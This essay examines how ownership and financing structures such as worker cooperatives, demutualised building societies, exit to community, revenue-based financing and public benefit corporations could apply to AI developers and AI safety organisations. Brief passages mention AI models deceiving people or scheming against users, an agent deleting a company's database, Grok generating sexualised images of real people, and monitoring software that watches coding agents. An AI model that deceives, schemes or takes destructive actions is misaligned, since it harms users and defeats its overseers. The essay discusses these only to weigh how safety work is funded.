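Benveniste's study of pay and productivity compared Italian companies bought by their workers with similar companies that restructured in the same year but kept ordinary owners. Base wages fell by 9 percent after the buyouts, but the workers' share of the profits roughly made up for it. Output per worker did not fall. Assets per worker were 21 percent lower. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the buyouts caused the difference, but it doesn't rule out the underinvestment that the theory predicts.

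Wages fell by 12.7 percent near the top of the scale and by 3.5 percent near the bottom. Many people would welcome the narrower pay gap, but it would be a serious problem for an AI developer, whose best researchers can leave for companies that offer very high pay and shares that might rise in value.

### How members sold the building societies

British building societies began in the 18th century as clubs whose members saved together to build houses. They grew into large mutual lenders owned by their savers and borrowers. Over about 150 years they built up a reported £16 billion in reserves, which no single generation of members could easily take.

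*Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) describes how a 1986 law changed this by letting a society convert into an investor-owned company and hand the value of its reserves to its current members. The Independent reported that 800,000 members of Cheltenham & Gloucester voted to accept a takeover by Lloyds Bank that paid them an average of £2,200 each. People known as carpetbaggers opened accounts at other societies in the hope of a similar windfall. Managers gained too, since running a bank brought higher pay and status. Cook and colleagues count borrowers among the losers because their loans became more expensive.

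This is mission drift by member vote, which is less likely in Hart and Zingales's model than drift through individual sales. Much of the windfall was value that later members would otherwise have used, so anyone who cared somewhat less about those later members than about their own family had a reason to vote yes.

The Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies* names ten societies that became banks or sold themselves to one between 1989 and 2000. None is still independent. The government had to nationalise Northern Rock and the mortgage business of Bradford & Bingley in 2008. Converting to banks probably made it easier for these two to take the risks that ruined them, but the Dunfermline, which was still a building society, also failed in the financial crisis.

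Some building societies protected themselves by making new members sign over any future windfall to charity. The locked reserves of Italian cooperatives serve the same purpose. An AI cooperative would need to lock its models and data as well as its cash, or its members could vote to sell the models and data to a company such as Google.

### Members who hire non-members

Worker cooperatives can drift even if they are never sold. Suppose ten members make $1 million a year, or $100,000 each, and adding ten more workers would double the total. If the newcomers join as members, everyone gets $100,000. If the cooperative hires them for $60,000 each, the original ten get $140,000 each. Members who keep making this second choice will eventually become ordinary employers.

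Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in Spain with about 70,000 workers, has expanded partly by hiring people who aren't members, and most people at its foreign factories are employees without a vote. But *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms*, a study of French cooperatives in the 1970s, found no growing reliance on hired workers. Uruguay discourages such hiring by withholding a tax break from cooperatives whose permanent hired staff exceed 20 percent of the number of members. An AI cooperative would be tempted to hire data labelers without making them members, since it could easily employ them by the hour in poorer countries.

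### Exit to community

A startup can become a cooperative after it is founded. In 2019 Nathan Schneider, who co-wrote *Shared Code*, proposed "exit to community" in an essay on the University of Colorado Boulder's website. A startup would transfer ownership to the people who rely on it most, such as its users or workers, instead of selling itself to a larger company or going public.

Open Collective, a website that helps open-source projects and community groups raise and manage money, managed to do this in 2024. It had raised about $2.8 million from investors, who owned just over half of the company. That year one of its largest customers closed, and the company lost about half its income. Some of the remaining customers, nonprofits that use the site to hold money for thousands of groups, formed a new nonprofit to take it over.

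The five organisations that now govern Open Collective's website together couldn't afford to buy it. According to Open Collective's announcement, its chief executive, Pia Mancini, donated all her shares to a new nonprofit. The company then bought the shares back from the nonprofit with the website and some start-up money, and kept the brand and most of its cash. In *The buyout*, a talk by two people who took part, Shannon Wray said the investors had never expected a huge success and by then had little choice. The site still depends heavily on one member organisation, which supplies most of the money but can't outvote the rest. Wray (2026) wrote that the group was still trying to become financially sustainable.

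Meetup, a website for organising local events, looked like a better candidate. Its founder wanted the users to own it, the users were already paying for it, and it was for sale cheaply. But in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Now We Know* (2024), Schneider recalls that he and his collaborators "simply could not find investors or lenders". Ampled struggled financially even after it became a cooperative. It was ineligible for most grants because it was legally a for-profit business, and the few lenders that favour cooperatives mainly wanted borrowers with physical premises. It shut down in 2023 with 852 artists on the site, according to Hypebot's *Indie music fan funding platform Ampled to shut down*.

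Open Collective's members succeeded largely because its investors had put in little and the company was in trouble. If Lantern's 500 clinics bought out its investors after the third round, each clinic would need $200,000 just to return the $100 million those investors had paid. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Building The CI Corporation* rates exit to community 3 out of 9 for readiness and ordinary cooperatives 9.

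### What could a cooperative afford?

Training a leading model costs more than a cooperative could raise from its members alone. Ten million members paying $20 a month would bring in $2.4 billion a year. Anthropic spent about twice that on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, on top of its long-term contracts. The cooperative would also need a good model before it could attract ten million paying members. Less advanced models can be much cheaper. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in late 2024, cost $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips.

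Public money could help a cooperative build and run AI systems. From 1936, American government loans helped rural cooperatives bring electricity to places that private companies had neglected. Schneider points out that such cooperatives now run nuclear power plants. But those loans paid for equipment that would last for decades, whereas a leading AI model can be out of date within a year.

Adapting an existing model is far more realistic. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Suppose the 500 clinics start with one of these and rent eight suitable chips for $3 an hour each.

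| Task | Total cost | Cost per clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model further for three days | $1,700 | about $3 |
| Paying doctors $5 each to label 20,000 X-rays | $100,000 | $200 |
| Running the model on the eight chips for a year | $210,000 | $420 |

These prices are illustrative and leave out programmers, medical trials and regulatory approval, which would probably cost much more. But a group of small clinics could afford the computing. The cooperative would still depend on other companies to publish good models and rent out chips.

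READ-COOP, a European cooperative based in Innsbruck, Austria, already works roughly like this. Its members include archives, libraries and universities, and it runs Transkribus, a service that reads historical handwriting. Users can correct some sample pages and use them to train a model to read one clerk's writing. European Union research grants provided much of the early money, so Transkribus was already a working product when the cooperative took it over in 2019.

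Members can also pool data that no company has. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five tribes and is a charity, not a formal cooperative. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of spoken Māori for it in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to train transcription software built on Mozilla's free software. It has refused to sell the recordings because it wants Māori people to decide who profits from their language.

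*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that data cooperatives usually lack the computing power to use the data they collect, and that large ones struggle to monitor their members' behaviour. It concludes that they last only if they also arrange a supply of computing power. Te Hiku needed fairly little, since a speech recogniser for one language is much smaller than a general chatbot.

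### Should the people affected own AI?

*Social.Wiki* (2026) argues that schemes to make website owners more accountable leave users relying on the owners' goodwill, which new leaders or market pressure can end. Users who own the website can replace its managers themselves. *Participatory AI* (2025) adds that AI companies make money from data and expertise that communities supplied, so it is only fair that those communities share in the proceeds as well as the decisions. O'Neill and colleagues would even turn the leading AI laboratories into nonprofits under collective ownership.

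But a cooperative's members may want profit as much as investors do, as the building societies' members did. If OpenAI had been a worker cooperative in November 2023, the staff could have voted to bring Sam Altman back. They wouldn't have had shares to sell at an $80 billion valuation, which might have changed some minds, but they would still have shared any yearly surplus. In a cooperative owned by hundreds of millions of users, the problem would instead be passive members. Cook and colleagues describe how building society members became mostly passive as the societies grew, leaving boards that in effect chose their own successors.

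The other reply is that much of the risk from AI falls on people who are neither workers nor customers. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, people who never used the model lose electricity too. O'Neill and colleagues accept this, and say that because all of humanity has a stake, there is also a strong case for governments to take over AI development or share it through an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre.

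Even the clinics' cooperative would have to consider people who aren't members. If its software could read X-rays without a doctor but missed one collapsed lung in fifty, the clinics would save money by using it, and their patients would bear most of the risk. The cooperative could make patients a third class of member, alongside clinics and staff, but it would have to settle the conflicts that Hansmann thinks make mixed membership rare.

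## How can a company raise money without promising an exit?

Foundations, trusts and cooperatives determine who votes in a company, but the company still needs money to pay its staff before it earns much. Investors need an exit when selling their shares is the only way to make a profit. A company can avoid promising an exit by paying investors out of its earnings, or by taking money from people who expect nothing back.

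### Customers, donors and lenders

Customers are the simplest source of money, because they get no shares, votes or board seats. But few will pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, and a company can come to depend on one large customer, as Mozilla depends on Google.

Grants and donations also don't change who owns the company, and they can pay for work that nobody would buy. But relying on them is risky because a few funders may supply nearly all the money. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a 2026 essay that covers both sides of the question, reports that the FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. Hundreds of millions of dollars in expected grants never arrived.

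A lender gets fixed repayments and usually has no vote while the borrower keeps paying. But Drexel University's *The Rise of Revenue Based Financing* notes that lenders tend to want buildings or equipment as security, which rules out many young companies. A company that can't repay may also lose its independence. When MPower, the student lender, ran short of cash, it gave its creditors the right to take about 85 percent of its shares.

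### A share of revenue, up to a limit

Under revenue-based financing, investors receive a fixed percentage of a company's revenue until they have received an agreed total. Suppose a company with $5 million in yearly revenue raises $1 million and promises investors 5 percent of its revenue until they have received $3 million. The first year's payment is $250,000.

| | Revenue stays at $5 million | Revenue grows 30% a year |
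|---|---|---|
| Time until investors have $3 million | 12 years | about 6 years |
| Investors' return per year | about 23% | about 34% |

A venture fund that triples its money in ten years earns about 12 percent a year. The revenue-share investors earn more, even over 12 years, because they start getting money back in the first year. But these returns are for a company that survives. If half the companies in a group failed before paying anything, the group's return would fall to about 7 percent without growth, or 11 percent with it.

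A foundation or a wealthy family that wants a steady income might accept these terms. A venture fund could hardly accept them, because it needs the return from one company to pay for all its other investments. If Lantern, the X-ray company, sold for $4.2 billion, a 10 percent stake would bring in $420 million, while the revenue-share investors would still get $3 million.

Real contracts are usually less generous to investors than this example. Drexel University's *Innovative Capital for Small Businesses* gives typical terms as 2 to 5 percent of revenue until the company has paid a total of 1.4 to 2 times the original investment. If half the companies failed before paying anything, investors whose returns were capped at twice their money would only break even, so they have to choose companies that already have fairly reliable sales. Even at 5 percent, a startup with $200,000 in annual revenue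 would pay $10,000 a year and take 300 years to pay $3 million.

The arrangement takes a share of revenue, not profit, so it can be hard on companies with thin margins. At a 5% share, a company that keeps 10 cents of each dollar of revenue would hand over half its profit. The investors still prefer fast growth, because it gets them paid sooner. But they have no reason to want a sale, and once their payments reach the limit, they have no further claim on the company.

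### Buybacks, non-voting shares and funds without a deadline

A company can sell shares and keep the right to buy them back at an agreed price, as Buffer did. Aguirre suggests making this right a standard term, with a price that gives investors a return of 7 to 10 percent a year. That would let a founder end a disagreement with investors about growth without finding a buyer for the whole company.

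Only successful companies can afford to use the right to buy back their shares, which makes it hard for a fund to recover its losses on the others. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten startups. Five fail, and the other five buy back their shares after five years at 10 percent a year. The fund gets back about $8 million of its $10 million. To earn 9 percent a year overall, it would need roughly 25 percent a year from the survivors. Aguirre accepts that funds would have to pick more winners, manage companies better or expect lower returns. The Collective Intelligence Project rates capped returns, which rely on buybacks of this kind, only 2 out of 9 for readiness.

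Because non-voting shares don't limit investors' gains, they can raise far more money than financing that does. Their holders can't elect directors or outvote the people in charge, but they still want dividends or a chance to sell. Non-voting shares therefore do little to change what investors hope the company will do.

An evergreen fund has no end date, so it faces no pressure to sell a company because a ten-year term is running out. This helps less if the fund's investors want the same yearly return. At 12 percent a year, an investment has to triple in ten years, grow 5.5 times in fifteen, and grow almost ten times in twenty. For this reason, Aguirre rejects simply lengthening funds. An evergreen fund makes more sense if its companies pay it regularly, since it can pass the cash on to its investors or put it into new companies.

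### Two funds that tried

Indie.vc began in 2015 as an experiment inside an ordinary venture firm. It invested in nearly 40 companies that wanted to become profitable without putting growth above all else, and it let founders buy back much of the stake they had sold. When the firm announced that its next fund would focus on this model, it lost around 80 percent of its investors and raised $25 million, compared with $85 million for the previous fund. Axios' *Venture capital platform Indie.vc is shutting down* (2021) reported that Indie.vc's companies raised new rounds more slowly, so the value of the fund's holdings rose more slowly on paper. Limited partners also disliked an investment that was partly a share and partly a loan, because they budget for the two separately.

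Indie.vc later returned as a separate fund. It now offers founders standard equity with "No fancy terms, paybacks, or earn outs," according to its page *Why Indie exists*.

The Calm Company Fund invested in about 80 companies in return for a share of founders' earnings. In *Calm Company Fund is taking a break*, Tringas (2024) explained that the investment idea worked and few of the companies had failed, but the firm's four small funds didn't bring in enough fees to pay the eight to ten people it needed. For example, a $10 million fund that sets aside 15 percent for fees has $150,000 a year to spend over ten years. Larger funds would have solved the problem, but big institutions wanted to see cash returns first, and those were still years away.

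Tringas was judging his own investments at an early stage, so his claim that the idea works calls for some caution. Still, both funds stopped because they couldn't persuade enough limited partners to invest, not because their companies were failing. This suggests that founders who want this kind of money will have trouble finding it even if their companies are suitable.

### Paying fund managers for social results

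A less drastic approach is to keep venture funds but change their terms. Aguirre suggests that a $100 million fund could put $1 million into each of fifty startups, then another $3 million into each of about a third of them. If it ended up owning 15 percent of each company in that smaller group, eight sales at $250 million each would triple its money, without a billion-dollar company. This would ease the pressure on each company to become enormous. But the companies would still have to be sold, and Lantern would still disappoint its investors if it were worth only $100 million.

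She also wants to cut the yearly fee, which can reward partners for poor results. A $100 million fund that only doubles its money over ten years, no better than the stock market, still pays its partners $40 million. She raises the option of combining a lower fee with a larger share of the profit. This could easily make things worse for companies' missions, because partners would depend even more on large exits. It would also hurt small funds like Calm's, which already couldn't support themselves on their fees.

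Her proposal to tie partners' pay to social results is more promising, and some funds already do this. ImpactAlpha's *More impact fund managers tie their compensation to impact* reports that New Forests ties 20 percent of its profit share in Africa to social and environmental results, while the European manager Impact Partners ties all of its own.

The percentage matters a great deal. Suppose a fund expects a $500 million profit, of which its partners would keep $100 million. Abandoning the rural clinics would raise the profit to $700 million and the partners' share to $140 million. If they lost a fifth of that share for missing their social target, they would still keep $112 million, which is $12 million more than if they had stuck with the clinics. If the whole share depended on the target, they would get nothing for abandoning the clinics, but a badly chosen target could then do a lot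 of damage.

Choosing a good target is hard. If Lantern's investors counted the X-rays it read for rural clinics, the company could meet its target by reading them carelessly. Goodwin's *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes arrangements in which the fund manager sets and weights the targets, so managers have an obvious reason to choose easy ones. According to figures from the verification firm BlueMark in ImpactAlpha's *Why don’t more impact fund managers tie compensation to impact*, 85 percent of investors have a theory of how their fund produces its social results, but only 15 percent have well-established evidence for it. Roughly a third of impact managers link pay to impact in some way. The independent checks that Aguirre wants would make cheating harder, but they can't fix a poor measure.

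### A small safety research group

Suppose ten researchers study how AI models deceive people, and spend $3 million a year on salaries and computing. Nobody would buy most of their findings, which are more useful if everyone can read them for free. Grants suit this group best, and it should seek several funders so that losing one wouldn't force it to close. It could also test models for AI developers for a fee, if its contracts let it publish unwelcome results. A nonprofit with an independent board is enough, because there are no investors to keep out.

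The group might still become a company later. Luthien, a small safety organisation, began turning itself into a PBC in 2026, partly because it had joined a startup programme that accepts only for-profit companies. It also found grants too slow, and was still waiting for the US tax authorities to let donors deduct their gifts. Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a director who guards the mission, but the founders have put off filling the seat and set no deadline. Until they fill it, the mission depends mainly on the founders, whose shares carry seven votes each.

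So even a nonprofit with no plans to convert should settle some terms with its donors early, such as who will own the research, what a new company would have to pay for it, and what will happen to unspent grants.

### A company that sells safety tools

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, announced in January 2026 that it was moving from a nonprofit to a PBC, with a new team to sell software that monitors AI coding agents (Apollo Research, 2026). The PBC bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It raised a first round from investors and still expects donations to pay for its policy work and some of its research.

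A company like this may need several million dollars before it has much to sell, so it can't start by offering investors a share of revenue. It could first sell ordinary shares with a buyback right, then use revenue-based financing once its sales are steady.

Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for independent directors who may put the mission first. These directors can vote for the mission in every board decision, but the others can outvote them, two to one on a board of three and four to two on a board of six. *A Great Start for an Incorruptible Company*, a guide to a model charter by the law firm Jason Wiener p.c., describes a stronger version. It gives the mission director one more vote than there are directors, so on a board of five that director would have six votes against the others' four. An outside guardian would also have to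 approve a sale, a change of mission or the end of PBC status.

Founders have to settle such terms before the first investment, while they still own everything. SaaS Club's *Do the 2-Page PBC Conversion Before You Take a Cent of Investment* relays Eric Ries's advice to convert to a public benefit corporation while fewer than five people own shares, because after outside investment the change requires shareholders' consent and rounds of legal review. The first contract should also set the buyback price, because no investor will offer a low one once the company is valuable.

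Founders should also limit who can end up with the shares. *An Open Punch List for Incorruptible Organizations*, a checklist based on Ries's ideas, gives the example of FTX, which bought a large stake in Anthropic in 2022. After FTX went bankrupt, the people handling its debts sold the stake to new investors, including a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The stake carried no voting rights, which limited the harm.

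### A developer of leading models

None of the gentler forms of financing can raise enough for a company that trains the most capable models. Anthropic raised about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If Anthropic had instead promised investors 5 percent of revenue until they tripled their money, repayment would have taken about a century if revenue stayed at that level, or 13 years if it grew 30 percent every year. Investors would have little reason to accept those terms if they could buy shares with unlimited gains.

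The remaining option is to sell shares with few or no votes and have a guardian elect most of the board. Before the first investment, the founders should settle who chooses the guardian, who can remove it, whether it can stop a release, and how it will pay for its own experts. Suppliers who invest should get no votes. These terms are much harder to win later, as OpenAI discovered with its profit caps. According to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, the company's old structure seemed to make investors nervous.

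Investors have some reason to be nervous. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that OpenAI's nonprofit board almost wiped out its investors when it dismissed Sam Altman, and may also have made the company less safe. A famous team can raise money despite this risk, but *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* casts doubt on whether other startups could, since such terms may put off managers and staff as well as investors. An unknown developer would probably have to choose between strong protections and enough money to compete.

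### Should AI safety work happen in startups?

Apollo and Luthien are part of a wider debate about whether people who want to make AI safer should start companies. *AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026) makes the fullest case that they should. Venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. Flapping Airplanes, a young company, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety funders give in a year. A startup that loses one investor can go to many others, whereas a nonprofit that loses a funder may have nowhere else to ask. A startup can also offer shares to engineers who would otherwise join a leading AI developer, and its founders can spend their earnings on more safety work.

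Raising money quickly matters more if powerful AI is only a few years away. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, expects AI systems to do more and more safety research. In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) he estimated that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. He thinks venture investors generally decide faster than donors. He also expects companies to become the most influential organisations in AI safety, as they have in most fields, and would rather they were run by people who care about extreme risks.

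Selling a product also shows whether anyone wants it. A research group can spend years on the wrong problem if its donors stay persuaded, but a company whose tools don't work loses customers. A product can also bring a safety method into use at thousands of businesses, where a paper alone would protect nobody. Mawby and Landes add that once companies can buy a safeguard, governments can require it. BlueDot Impact's blog, which published their essay, also lists possible products, including model audits, monitoring software and insurance with terms that depend on safety.

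The main objection is that customers pay to solve their own problems. A bank will buy software that stops an AI agent from leaking its clients' data, but has much less reason to pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its own developers. *Why AI safety should be for profit* quotes the charity founder Kat Woods, who says nonprofits "slightly distort your incentives" while for-profits "massively" distort them. She thinks going fast doesn't help if the company is headed in the wrong direction. Some readers of Mawby and Landes's essay also worried that better safety tools would make AI more profitable and so speed up the race to build it.

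Hobbhahn accepts much of this. He calls safety products "an actively bad idea" if the market rewards something other than safety. His case for monitoring software depends on future systems failing in ways that resemble today's failures. A tool that catches an agent deleting a company's database would then also help catch one that is scheming against its users. He admits that nobody has yet shown this in practice. Before Apollo converted, he warned that founders find it very easy to rationalise each step toward profit.

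Mawby and Landes reply that mission drift can be healthy if the original mission was a poor one. That is sometimes true, but low sales are weak evidence that a mission was poor. A company that stops studying rare catastrophes because nobody will pay for the work has learned almost nothing about how likely they are, only what customers want.

The case for startups is therefore strongest where a failure hurts the buyer, as with leaked data or a deleted database. Regulation can extend that case to other harms. xAI restricted image generation in its Grok chatbot after the chatbot had produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Where the harm falls on people who aren't customers, and no law makes the company pay for it, donors or governments will probably have to fund the work.

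Much of the case for venture capital is also a case for having customers, which a company can do without venture capital. A monitoring company with $5 million in sales would get the same feedback from its customers if it raised its next $1 million by offering investors a share of revenue. Venture capital has a clearer advantage before the first sale. A donor might pay for a prototype at that stage, but few donors could pay for the engineers and computing needed to turn it into a product within a year.
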